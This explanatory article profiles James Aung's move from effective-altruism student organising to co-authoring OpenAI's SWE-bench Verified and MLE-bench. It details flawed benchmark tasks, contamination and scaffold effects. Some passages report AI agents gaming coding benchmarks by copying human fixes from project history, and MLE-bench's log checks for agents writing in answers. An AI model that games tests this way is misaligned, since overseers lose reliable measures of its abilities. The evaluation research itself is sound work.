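# James Aung and the measurement of AI agents' ability to do machine learning research

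## From university organising to AI evaluation

James Aung is a co-author of three evaluations that OpenAI published in 2024 and 2025 to measure how well AI systems write software and do machine learning research. SWE-bench Verified (2024) is a set of repair tasks, drawn from open-source software projects, that human developers checked for fairness. MLE-bench (2024) consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine learning models. PaperBench (2025) requires an AI system to replicate published machine learning research from scratch. Before working on these evaluations, Aung organised and supported university groups in effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and act on it, and then helped run a course on machine learning safety.

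Each of the three evaluations is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The systems tested here are agents, language models that work in steps, running code and using tools to finish a task. The scaffold is the program that prompts the model, gives it tools and decides when it stops. The same model can score quite differently in two scaffolds, so a score describes the model and scaffold together. To interpret a score, researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the score people reach on the same tasks. This comparison can mislead if there is contamination, meaning that the internet text a model learned from included the benchmark's tasks or solutions. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. The broader aim of these measurements is to find out how close AI has come to automated AI research and development,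 in which AI systems do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems.

### Student groups and the Global Challenges Project

Aung ran the effective altruism group at Oxford. In early 2021 he coordinated organisers at six universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Harvard, Yale, Stanford and Brown) as they wrote documents explaining how their groups worked. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports such groups around the world, reported the project in its update for that quarter. The organisers wrote the documents for one another, and an organiser from the Philippines who asked to read them was told that the writers would need to clean them up first.

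That spring Aung received funding to support student groups full time. The EA Infrastructure Fund pays for the movement's own support work, and Buck Shlegeris, who managed grants there, explained the reasons in the fund's *May 2021* (2021). One grant of $84,000 paid a year's salaries for Aung, Emma Abele, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight to develop resources and programmes for students. Another, of $55,200, let Aung and Abele bring roughly ten student organisers to Oxford to live together over the summer. Shlegeris's decision rested mainly on his confidence in the people. Abele had run the group at Brown, and both her group and Aung's were reputed to be among the most successful anywhere. Aung had also co-developed a career mentoring programme for students. Shlegeris set no recruitment target and planned to judge any renewal by whether organisers found the team helpful and whether its materials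 were good.

The team called itself the Student Career Team before it became the Global Challenges Project (GCP). The same fund's next report on the team, *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022), named Abele, Aung and Sleight as GCP's leaders and announced a further $174,000 for salaries and for the university groups that GCP managed. By then the team had run the Oxford summer programme, taken over the service EA Books Direct and begun advising groups.

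GCP's founders are harder to identify than its leaders. Abele wrote in her forum profile that she was starting it, and described it as a "meta" organisation, one that supports the movement instead of working directly on a cause. Daniel and colleagues named leaders but no founders. Aung was on the team from its first grant, which makes him an early leader, but neither account identifies him as a founder.

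GCP's early work was for people who already ran groups. In April 2022 it held a three-night gathering in the English countryside for student organisers who had come to London for an EA conference. According to Global Challenges Project's *About the Group Organiser Summit*, CEA was a partner in the event, and attendees paid nothing for the gathering or the London conference.

Later GCP began working with students directly. Its three-day workshops covered the arguments that advanced AI and biotechnology could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. GCP advertised a free workshop in Berkeley over a Thanksgiving break for students interested in effective altruism, who would also meet professionals in both fields. For 2025 it planned six workshops in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley, and by then described the subject as AI safety and biosecurity. GCP's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*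 gave typical attendance as 20 to 35 and the price as $35, including meals and accommodation.

Grants to GCP from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, shifted in the same way. Open Philanthropy recommended $687,589 for EA community building, including a summer programme for group leaders and a scheme that paired newer members with experienced ones. The announcement is undated, but these purposes match GCP's early work. A grant of $441,000 followed in March 2024 for student workshops on risks from AI and biotechnology. *Global Challenges Project General Support* (2024) describes it as a follow-up to support from March 2023. Open Philanthropy added $496,000 for the workshops in November 2024. Aung had moved into evaluation by then, since OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified, which he co-authored, that August. It is uncertain whether he had left GCP by March 2024.

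### The dispute over student recruitment

On 12 May 2022, three weeks after GCP's gathering in the countryside, Theo Hawking published *Bad omens in current community building* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Hawking argued that student groups were driving away the people the movement most needed.

The evidence was a handful of cases. A friend of Hawking had joined an introductory course and raised objections in the first session. The organisers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and then built on the claims he had disputed. Hawking had avoided the local group at university because it offered a friendly walk and career advice, and seemed to be trying too hard, like a student religious group. Some organisers read their introductions from scripts, or recorded details of conversations without asking, in the kind of database a sales team keeps on its customers. One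 admitted to Hawking that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves.

Hawking blamed a number. The movement's strategists wanted more "highly engaged EAs", people who organise their careers around its ideas, and such people are easy to count. They also wanted good judgement and healthy debate, which are not. By the time the strategy reached a student who had known about effective altruism for a few months, only the countable part was left. This is Goodhart's law: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure. (AI benchmarks have the same weakness once developers start training towards them.)

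Hawking illustrated the mechanism with two imagined newcomers. Alice has heard many strange ideas argued well, enjoys finding flaws in them and suspends judgement. Bob is looking for direction and half hopes the arguments are right. An organiser who has a free hour and a duty to produce engaged members will spend that hour on Bob. Each choice may be reasonable, but recruits recruit others, and over the years the movement fills with people like Bob. Hawking thought this would do the movement serious harm. A survey of EA leaders had ranked government expertise, management and the ability to set priorities above technical AI skill as talents in short supply, and people with those talents seemed to Hawking less likely to convert quickly.

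One commenter fairly objected that Alice and Bob were pure speculation, and that it was as easy to imagine a sceptic who is drawn to the movement and a follower who joins some other club. A Cambridge organiser reported that colleagues at a fair for new students overheard about ten groups of three calling effective altruism a cult, out of two or three thousand passers-by. These figures give little indication of how many able people the movement lost. Hawking had conceded that the loss would be hard to see, since people who leave after one talk seldom explain why.

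Aung replied at length, introducing himself as James from the Global Challenges Project. He restated Hawking's case point by point and agreed with all the specific advice. Hawking had advised organisers to stop thinking in terms of producing highly engaged EAs, ask outsiders whether an activity looks off-putting, seek criticism, and be wary of rewarding agreement with social approval.

Aung disagreed with Hawking about the cause. In his experience, most group leaders had only a few hours a week for the work alongside their degrees, and found it stressful. He thought they did favour people who already agreed, because those conversations were easier and they lacked the time or patience for others. He doubted that the official metric had much to do with it. CEA's definition of a highly engaged EA was vague, the leaders he had talked to did not seem to be chasing it, and most groups were too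 small and chaotic to optimise for anything. He asked for anecdotes to the contrary. If he was right, he wrote, there was a case for giving student groups more resources, so that organisers could make better decisions and spend time with people like Alice.

He also addressed the charge that the movement resembled a cult, which he attributed to the amount of outreach and to how seriously members take the ideas. He wanted to keep the seriousness but change how organisers see their role. He argued that they owe people a chance to hear the ideas and engage with them, but have no duty to make anyone agree, and that organisers who accept that some people never will can help the rest make up their own minds. "A patient EA carefully explains ideas, a hurried EA aims to persuade," he wrote. He also wanted more groups with narrower purposes, on effective giving, rationality, entrepreneurship, animal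 welfare or AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), so that students could join one without adopting a whole outlook.

The advice on patience is more convincing than the case for more resources. Aung's evidence was his impression of group leaders, who, for the reason Hawking had given, are poorly placed to know why sceptics leave. He also worked for an organisation whose business was supporting student groups. He wrote that as a newcomer he had been fervent about outreach but bad at it. The conclusions seemed obvious to him and the stakes enormous, so he argued unconvincingly with people who disagreed. The cause was his conviction rather than a lack of time, and a fervent organiser given more time may just press more people.

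*University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023) gives the example of a retreat that its author, a former president of a student group, hosted for students from four American universities. The retreat went well socially, but the organiser felt like a failure afterwards for not having convinced any of the students to take effective altruism seriously, despite knowing that this was not necessarily the goal. The story involves no explicit target, which favours Aung's view over Hawking's. But the organiser had enough resources to host a retreat and still aimed to convert people.

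Funders' reports also suggest that Aung gave the metric too little weight. In its explanation of the 2021 grants that his own team received, the EA Infrastructure Fund called university groups one of the most important sources of highly engaged members. Daniel and colleagues described a grant to the Durham group to raise the number of engaged and highly engaged EAs there, and another at Auckland to move students "down the funnel". This doesn't prove that organisers felt pressure, but the funders did think in those terms. Money wasn't especially hard to get, either. The fund approved 78.5% of applications in the last four months of 2021, and its managers suspected the rate was high because an unusually large share came from university groups, whose applications they tended to approve more often.

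Comparing how many early sceptics stayed in well-funded and poorly funded groups would settle the matter. Without that comparison, Aung's inference is plausible for organisers who are merely tired but doubtful for zealous ones.

### What became of AI safety groups

Separate support for AI safety groups, one of the narrower kinds Aung had hoped to see, arrived within about two years. CEA began it in response to demand, as a pilot within its mentoring programme for EA organisers. In April 2024 CEA's Uni Groups Team publicised a search for a co-founder to take the work into a new organisation, which became Kairos. CEA wanted to concentrate on groups that teach EA's general principles and aren't tied to one cause. In its first round after the separation, the programme accepted 35 applicants from 31 groups and gave them three weeks of mentoring to plan their semester.

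CEA's treatment of ordinary EA groups over the same period is relevant to Aung's case for more resources. It continued to mentor them, reaching 189 organisers from 34 countries in 2024. It also reported that groups regularly suffered when leaders failed to hand over properly to their successors, which fits his picture of small and chaotic clubs. But it stopped guaranteeing stipends to organisers of new groups because it believed the money could do more good elsewhere.

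GCP ended up at Kairos as well. Topaz announced the takeover on the EA Forum, writing that GCP's former leaders had accepted other opportunities and that the workshops would pause, with the next one likely in March or April 2026. Kairos already ran a support programme for student groups and a remote research mentorship programme called SPAR, and expected the three programmes to send participants to one another. Its case for the workshops was rather loose. They cost about as much per participant as SPAR, and Kairos believed their effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude" of SPAR's, which could mean several times smaller.

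### From a safety course to OpenAI

Aung had moved towards the technical side by 2023. His EA Forum profile, under the name james, includes two announcements of Intro to ML Safety, an eight-week online course from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, designed the course and recorded the lectures. Aung publicised it and was the contact for participants' questions. The profile also has a transcript of a talk by the philosopher Derek Parfit and advice on hiring a remote assistant. His long comment to Hawking is the main thing he wrote there about student groups.

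The course was for people who already knew some deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and were considering research careers. It took at least five hours a week, and those who finished the spring round, from February to April 2023, received $500. It began with hazard analysis, which engineers in other industries use to model accidents. It then covered robustness (whether a model still behaves acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs), monitoring (how to detect misuse, hidden functions and unexpected abilities) and alignment. The last weeks covered uses of AI that might make society safer and ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Participants completed two programming assignments, on topics such as detecting anomalous inputs. They also read research papers, including some about testing. One was about how well reading comprehension systems perform when someone adds misleading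 sentences to the text. Someone who helped design the course said it taught less engineering than one well-known alternative and contained less conceptual argument than another, and that its strength was teaching people to read current research.

The announcements show that a year before SWE-bench Verified, Aung was working among people who treated AI safety as an experimental subject. They are only limited evidence that this prepared him for OpenAI, because he helped to run a course that someone else had designed, and they contain nothing about his own technical work.

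By then OpenAI had begun to organise its own testing for severe risks. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), written for a US Senate forum that December, described the focus of the company's new Preparedness team as catastrophic risk. A forum post by an OpenAI employee, *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, said the team would be the main one doing evaluations, forecasting and risk assessment for catastrophic risk, and would write and maintain the company's policy on the subject.

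That policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities OpenAI tracks and what safeguards each requires before the company goes further with a model. The safeguards therefore depend on evaluations that measure those capabilities accurately. The 2023 version had a category called "Model Autonomy", which covered how far a model could act without human direction. It included the ability to improve AI systems, along with abilities such as gathering resources. In 2025 OpenAI revised the framework and made AI self-improvement a separate category.

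The change affects what a test has to measure. A single category for autonomy does not distinguish an agent that could keep itself running on a rented server but is a poor researcher from one that could train excellent models but depends on people for everything else. A category for self-improvement requires evidence about machine learning work in particular. The Preparedness team still collects such evidence. An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, includes the task of tracking progress towards automating the company's own technical staff, so that OpenAI can decide how much to invest in alignment and security. Of the three evaluations with Aung's name on them, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench came out under the first version of the framework, and PaperBench, the latest, came out in April 2025, the month of the revision.

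## SWE-bench Verified: checking a test of software engineering

SWE-bench Verified began as an effort to fix SWE-bench, a benchmark that Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues had released in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI needed to measure how well models could do software work on their own, one of the abilities its Preparedness Framework covered, and SWE-bench was suitable for this. But OpenAI's testing showed that some of the tasks were close to impossible, so the scores understated what models could do. This was dangerous because OpenAI uses such scores to decide on safeguards.

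### How a task works

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. A GitHub user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an issue. A developer with a fix submits it as a pull request, often with tests that check the new code. Each SWE-bench task pairs an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the pull request that resolved it. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the files.

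The agent's patch is then run against two groups of tests that the agent never sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the developer's fix is applied, so they check that the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

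A correct solution can fail these tests because developers write them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that a function's "copy" option had no effect and asked whether they had missed something. One natural repair is to make the option work, but an agent that did so would still fail the hidden test. The project's developers decided to phase the option out instead, and the test passes only if the code issues a warning in their exact words, including the version in which the option will be removed. They settled on those words in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't read.

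### Three developers for every task

Aung was one of six people who contributed equally to the new version. Their ten co-authors included Jimenez and Yang. The team recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to check the tasks by hand. It first labelled 50 tasks itself and used them as an entrance test for the developers. It then drew 1,699 random tasks from SWE-bench and had three developers review each one separately.

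The developers judged whether the issue was too vague to be fair and whether the first group of tests would fail valid solutions, using a scale from 0 to 3 where 2 and 3 meant a severe problem. They also estimated how long the fix would take and could report any other major flaw. The team kept the worst of the three labels for each question and discarded every task with a 2, a 3 or another major flaw.

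By this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had unclear descriptions and 61.1% had unfair tests. The team discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, so at least 31% must have had both problems. About 540 tasks remained. The team chose 500 of them, keeping as many of the longest as it could and picking the rest at random.

Keeping the worst of the three labels can discard many sound tasks. Suppose each developer wrongly flags a sound task 20% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three pass it is 0.8³, or about 51%, so the rule discards about 49% of the sound tasks. The researchers called the filter overzealous, but preferred to lose good tasks if they could be more confident in the ones that remained.

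OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the best open-source scaffold, Agentless, solved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. To check whether the filter had simply removed the harder tasks, the team compared scores within bands of estimated difficulty. A shift towards easy tasks would raise the overall score but leave the score in each band unchanged. The scores rose within the bands, which is what would happen if the team had removed impossible tasks from all of them. The effect was clearest in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks, so the evidence is weaker for long tasks.

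GPT-4o's scores also give a rough idea of how many usable tasks the team discarded. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the third of tasks that the team kept, which accounts for about 10.5 points of its original 16% score. The other 5.5 points came from discarded tasks, so it had solved roughly 8% of those.

The benchmark still consisted mostly of small jobs. The developers judged that an engineer able to work out the solution would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 fixes, and more than an hour for only 45 (9%). Even a perfect score would therefore be weak evidence that a model could handle projects that last days. OpenAI also warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks already, because they came from public projects.

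### The 2026 reversal

AI companies adopted SWE-bench Verified as a standard measure of coding ability and reported their scores on it when they released new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributed much of the slowdown to the benchmark. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

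OpenAI had audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks materially flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, a solution to one task from the code-checking tool pylint could pass only if it created a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they covered work that the description didn't mention. The developer of a mathematics library, for example, had fixed three bugs in one pull request, but the task described only the third. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

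These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model had trouble with, which are more likely to be flawed. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the other 362 tasks may include more flawed ones. A model that solved every task except those 82 would have scored about 84%, so when the best score was 80.9%, there was little room left for honest improvement.

Many flawed tasks could get through even though one objection out of three was enough to remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 1,699 tasks were flawed, and that each developer overlooked a real flaw half the time and wrongly flagged a sound task 20% of the time. About 106 flawed tasks and 435 sound ones would survive, so the filter would remove about half of the sound tasks, and a fifth of the remaining tasks would still be flawed. The total is almost exactly the number that did survive,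 though other rates would fit too. The later reviewers also had an advantage in finding flaws, because they were looking at tasks on which a capable model had already failed.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives a newer, higher estimate, flagging 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%, as unfair. Aggarwal and Hu had two language models compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged a task only when both models judged that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. Among tasks already known to be fair or unfair, this method flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the fair ones. On average, the 30 best submissions to the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

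Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the unfair requirements and graded 2,186 failed patches again, and 61% passed. That is an upper bound on how many were correct, since a looser test can also let a wrong patch through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so weaker tests alone explain part of the 61% pass rate but probably not all of it.

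### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible, even though unfair tests should lower scores. An agent can pass a test that depends on an unstated detail only by guessing the detail, inferring it from the surrounding code or recalling it from training, as Aggarwal and Hu point out. Guessing can explain a few successes but is unlikely to explain all 31.

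There is more direct evidence from one task, based on Django, a tool for building websites. Its tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the recollection that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1, and that the code it was given might be from just before then. A person who knew Django well might have remembered the same thing, but success that depends on remembering later versions of a project doesn't carry over to new work, where those versions don't exist yet.

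OpenAI next tested how much of the benchmark models had memorized. It gave GPT-5 the description, human fix and tests for each task, and used it to prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or fixes. Gemini reproduced the central change of one human fix when given only the task's identifier. Claude reproduced a comment in the old code word for word. Because GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them in its prompts, another model checked the conversations for leaks.

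This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from memory. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats exposure and its effect on scores as separate questions, and reports broad susceptibility to contamination but fewer confirmed incidents. The usual precautions stop an agent from looking up the fix, but not from remembering it. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, the research group runs the benchmark without internet access and deletes the project history after each issue.

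Unfair tests lower scores, while memorization and overly weak tests raise them. Aggarwal and Hu cite a project called SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the 30 best submissions. A strong model's score on SWE-bench Verified can therefore be too high or too low to reflect its ability. The benchmark was more useful in 2024, when GPT-4o solved a third of it and a few dozen bad tasks mattered less.

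### SWE-Bench Pro and its repair

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks in several programming languages. People added written requirements to each issue so that agents would know what the tests covered. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

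The recommendation lasted five months. The day after it was made, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was tests so lenient that they barely checked the requested feature. In one task, the tests came from a version of the project with a bug that made an "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", so an agent that wrote the operator correctly would fail.

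In July OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew its advice. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and some of that rise may have come from copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark in June because some models took the answer from the project's history.

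That October a team from the AI companies Scale AI and Reflection AI released a repaired version, described in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). They repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. When reviewers changed an instruction after a confirmed complaint, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone before the team accepted it. The team also cut off internet access. Before that, one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of them.

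Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired tasks, failing four. This suggests that faults in the benchmark had caused many of the remaining failures on the original, although the comparison is imperfect because Opus 5 is newer than the models behind the 80.3% and the team had removed 89 tasks. The team also picked out 51 difficult tasks, on which systems scored between 52.9% and 98.0%. Dan and colleagues could not rule out memorisation, because the fixes were public before the companies trained these models.

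### What OpenAI reports now

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the coding results on its launch page include neither benchmark. OpenAI reported 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 74.1% on DeepSWE and 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, along with a score on internal tasks about moving databases.

Two of these benchmarks address the faults of SWE-bench. DeepSWE's 113 tasks were written from scratch, and their solutions were never submitted to the projects, which limits contamination. Epoch AI explains that the graders check what the program does, so an agent can solve the problem in its own way. FrontierCode, from the AI company Cognition, tests whether code is good enough for a project to accept, using criteria written by open-source maintainers. In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a harder edition, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%. Rojas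 (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reported results on it for OpenAI's November models. The contrast with 99.4% on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro suggests that writing code that passes tests is now much easier for agents than writing code a maintainer would want.

Internal tasks avoid contamination too, but outsiders can't inspect them. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every published score should come with a record of how people checked the benchmark, and complains that OpenAI never released its task-by-task verdicts from either 2026 audit. By contrast, Aung and his co-authors published all their annotations in 2024. Two years later, Aggarwal and Hu used those annotations to measure how often their own automatic judges were wrong.

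## MLE-bench: AI agents in Kaggle competitions

MLE-bench, which OpenAI published in October 2024, measures whether an agent can use a dataset to train a model that makes good predictions. SWE-bench Verified, published two months earlier, measures whether an agent can repair existing software. Aung was one of seven equal contributors among MLE-bench's twelve authors, who proposed it as a measure of model autonomy under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

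In a typical Kaggle competition, entrants receive examples with the right answers, such as photographs of cassava leaves labelled by disease, and train a model on them. They use the model to predict the answers for new examples, and Kaggle ranks the entrants by scoring their predictions on a metric it announced in advance.

### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built *MLE-bench* from a list of 5,673 completed Kaggle competitions. They dropped the "community" competitions, which Kaggle vets less strictly, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept a competition only if winning a medal took skills that matter in modern machine learning, the description was complete, and they could compute the metric on their own machines. They also avoided datasets widely used outside Kaggle. At least two engineers from leading AI companies screened each of the 75 competitions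 they chose.

One of the 75 competitions involves predicting how fast the molecules in mRNA vaccines degrade, and another involves reading ancient scrolls. The original prizes totaled $1.9 million. The team estimated how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time spent training models. The estimate was under two hours for 22 competitions, two to ten hours for 38, and more than ten hours for 15.

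Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a competition ends. In those cases the team set aside part of the public training data, usually 10%, as a new test set and gave agents the rest. It checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. The match can't be exact, though, and agents have less data to train on than the original entrants had. One competition, about images of kidney tissue, had only eight public training samples, and its new test set has three.

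### Medals and rules

Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

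MLE-bench places the agent's result on each competition's final human leaderboard, as if the agent had competed at the time. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the agent would have to come 200th or better for a bronze medal and 14th or better for a gold. The main score is the percentage of attempts that win any medal. A perfect score would require medals in all 75 competitions, and only nine people had ever won medals in that many.

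Each attempt lasts up to 24 hours on a machine with a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computation in training. Human contestants often have weeks or months. They can also submit several times a day and see how they score on part of the test data, whereas agents can only check that their submission is in a valid format.

The agent must train a model to make its predictions and may not write in answers from its own knowledge or look up other people's solutions. Chan and colleagues used a language model to check the logs of all medal-winning attempts for signs of cheating. It flagged 14.1% of o1-preview's medal-winning attempts for containing answers written by hand, but human reviewers found that all of these were false alarms. A separate program compared the agents' code with the top 50 public solutions to each competition, ignoring variable names, and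 found no close copies. That comparison can't detect an agent that remembers a winner's strategy and writes new code for it.

### Why the scaffold mattered

The 2024 results are far below what agents score now, but they include an unusually clear comparison of scaffolds. Chan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o in three scaffolds, then ran other models in the best one, AIDE.

| Model | Scaffold | Valid submission | Better than the median team | Any medal |
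|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

GPT-4o won about eleven times as many medals with the AIDE scaffold as with MLAB. AIDE, MLAB and OpenHands produced valid submissions at fairly similar rates, so most of the difference was in the quality of the submissions. About 16% of GPT-4o's valid submissions with AIDE won a medal, compared with 8% with OpenHands and 2% with MLAB.

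Weco AI built AIDE specifically for Kaggle. AIDE keeps a tree of programs, each a complete attempt at the problem. It runs each one, checks whether it works and how well it performs, and prompts the model to fix or improve it. AIDE stops after 24 hours or 500 programs, whichever comes first. OpenHands and MLAB are general-purpose scaffolds that give the model tools and let it choose what to do next. GPT-4o often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, even though its instructions were to keep improving for the full day. MLAB also tended to open files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window.

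No scaffold made the agents good at managing resources. They ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk and ended the run, and they seldom considered how long their code would take. They often failed to use the tool that would have flagged their submission as invalid.

Weco AI reported that AIDE beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle problems that Weco had chosen. Chan and colleagues found that the models available when Weco announced this would have beaten the median team on MLE-bench only about 10% of the time. They took this as evidence that MLE-bench's competitions were harder than Weco's.

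Aung and his co-authors also pointed out that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals, while a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. This comparison favors the agent because it entered 75 competitions, including some that never awarded medals, and could use techniques invented after the competitions closed.

### More attempts, time and hardware

Agents scored much higher when they could try each competition several times. o1-preview's score doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o needed six attempts to reach 17.0%, about the same as o1-preview's score with one.

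These figures use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chan and colleagues ran each competition n times, counted the c runs that won a medal, and worked out how often a random choice of k runs would include a winner:

pass@k = the average over all competitions of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen runs fail. Suppose an agent wins a medal in 2 of 16 runs of one competition. For one attempt, the formula gives 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%. For eight attempts, there are 12,870 ways to choose the runs, and 3,003 of them include no medal, so the formula gives 1 − 3,003/12,870, or 76.7%.

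o1-preview's average rose far less than this because its chances varied so much between competitions. If it had had a 16.9% chance in every competition, eight independent attempts would have produced a medal about 77% of the time. The actual figure of 34.1% means that it won repeatedly in some competitions and kept failing in many others.

Pass@k counts a success if any attempt wins a medal, on the assumption that someone can identify the winning attempt. MLE-bench's hidden answers make this possible, but someone with a new problem has no such answers and must choose by testing the candidates on data they already have, and may choose wrongly. AIDE had to choose among its own programs this way, and in longer runs its medal count sometimes fell because it had replaced a better program with a worse one.

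Extra time helped less than extra attempts. GPT-4o won medals in 11.8% of competitions when it had 100 hours for each, up from 8.7% with 24, and many of the medals came in the first couple of hours. Extra hardware made no clear difference. GPT-4o scored 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, differences within the margin of error. The researchers read several logs from the runs with two GPUs and found no attempt to use the second. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o was bad at using computing power, but a better agent might still benefit from more of it.

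### Two tests for contamination

Winners of Kaggle competitions often post explanations of their solutions, which may be in a model's training data. In early experiments, GPT-4 could continue the dataset from a well-known competition about Titanic survivors when given the first few rows. Chan and colleagues therefore tested in two ways whether familiarity with the competitions was raising GPT-4o's scores.

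The team first measured how familiar GPT-4o was with each competition. Language models assign a probability to each next piece of text, and tend to assign higher ones to text in their training data. The team averaged GPT-4o's probabilities over each competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts, which were usually written by winners. GPT-4o did no better in the competitions it was most familiar with.

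The team also rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove the competition's name, any mention of Kaggle and unnecessary text. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. If it had been matching descriptions seen in training to memorized solutions, its score should have fallen further.

These results make a large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a modest one. The margins of error are consistent with a drop of about two percentage points, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's score. Rewriting the description also doesn't disguise the data, which an agent might recognise.

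The results apply only to GPT-4o, since the team ran neither test on another model. Models remember different things depending on their training data, so the results could have been different even for o1-preview, which had the best score. The team had hoped to include Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiment, but Google's system kept blocking its answers as recitation. Chan and colleagues did not claim that the results would hold for later models, and they suggested adding new competitions regularly.

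### Scores since 2024

Better scaffolds kept raising scores even without better models. In May 2025 a system called R&D-Agent won medals in 22.4% of attempts using o1-preview, compared with about 17% for the same model with AIDE. Newer models raised scores much further. By February 2026 two systems built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, had reached 61.3% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, and MLEvolve needed only 12 hours per competition. MLEvolve won medals in 80.3% of attempts at the simplest competitions and 42.2% at the most complex.

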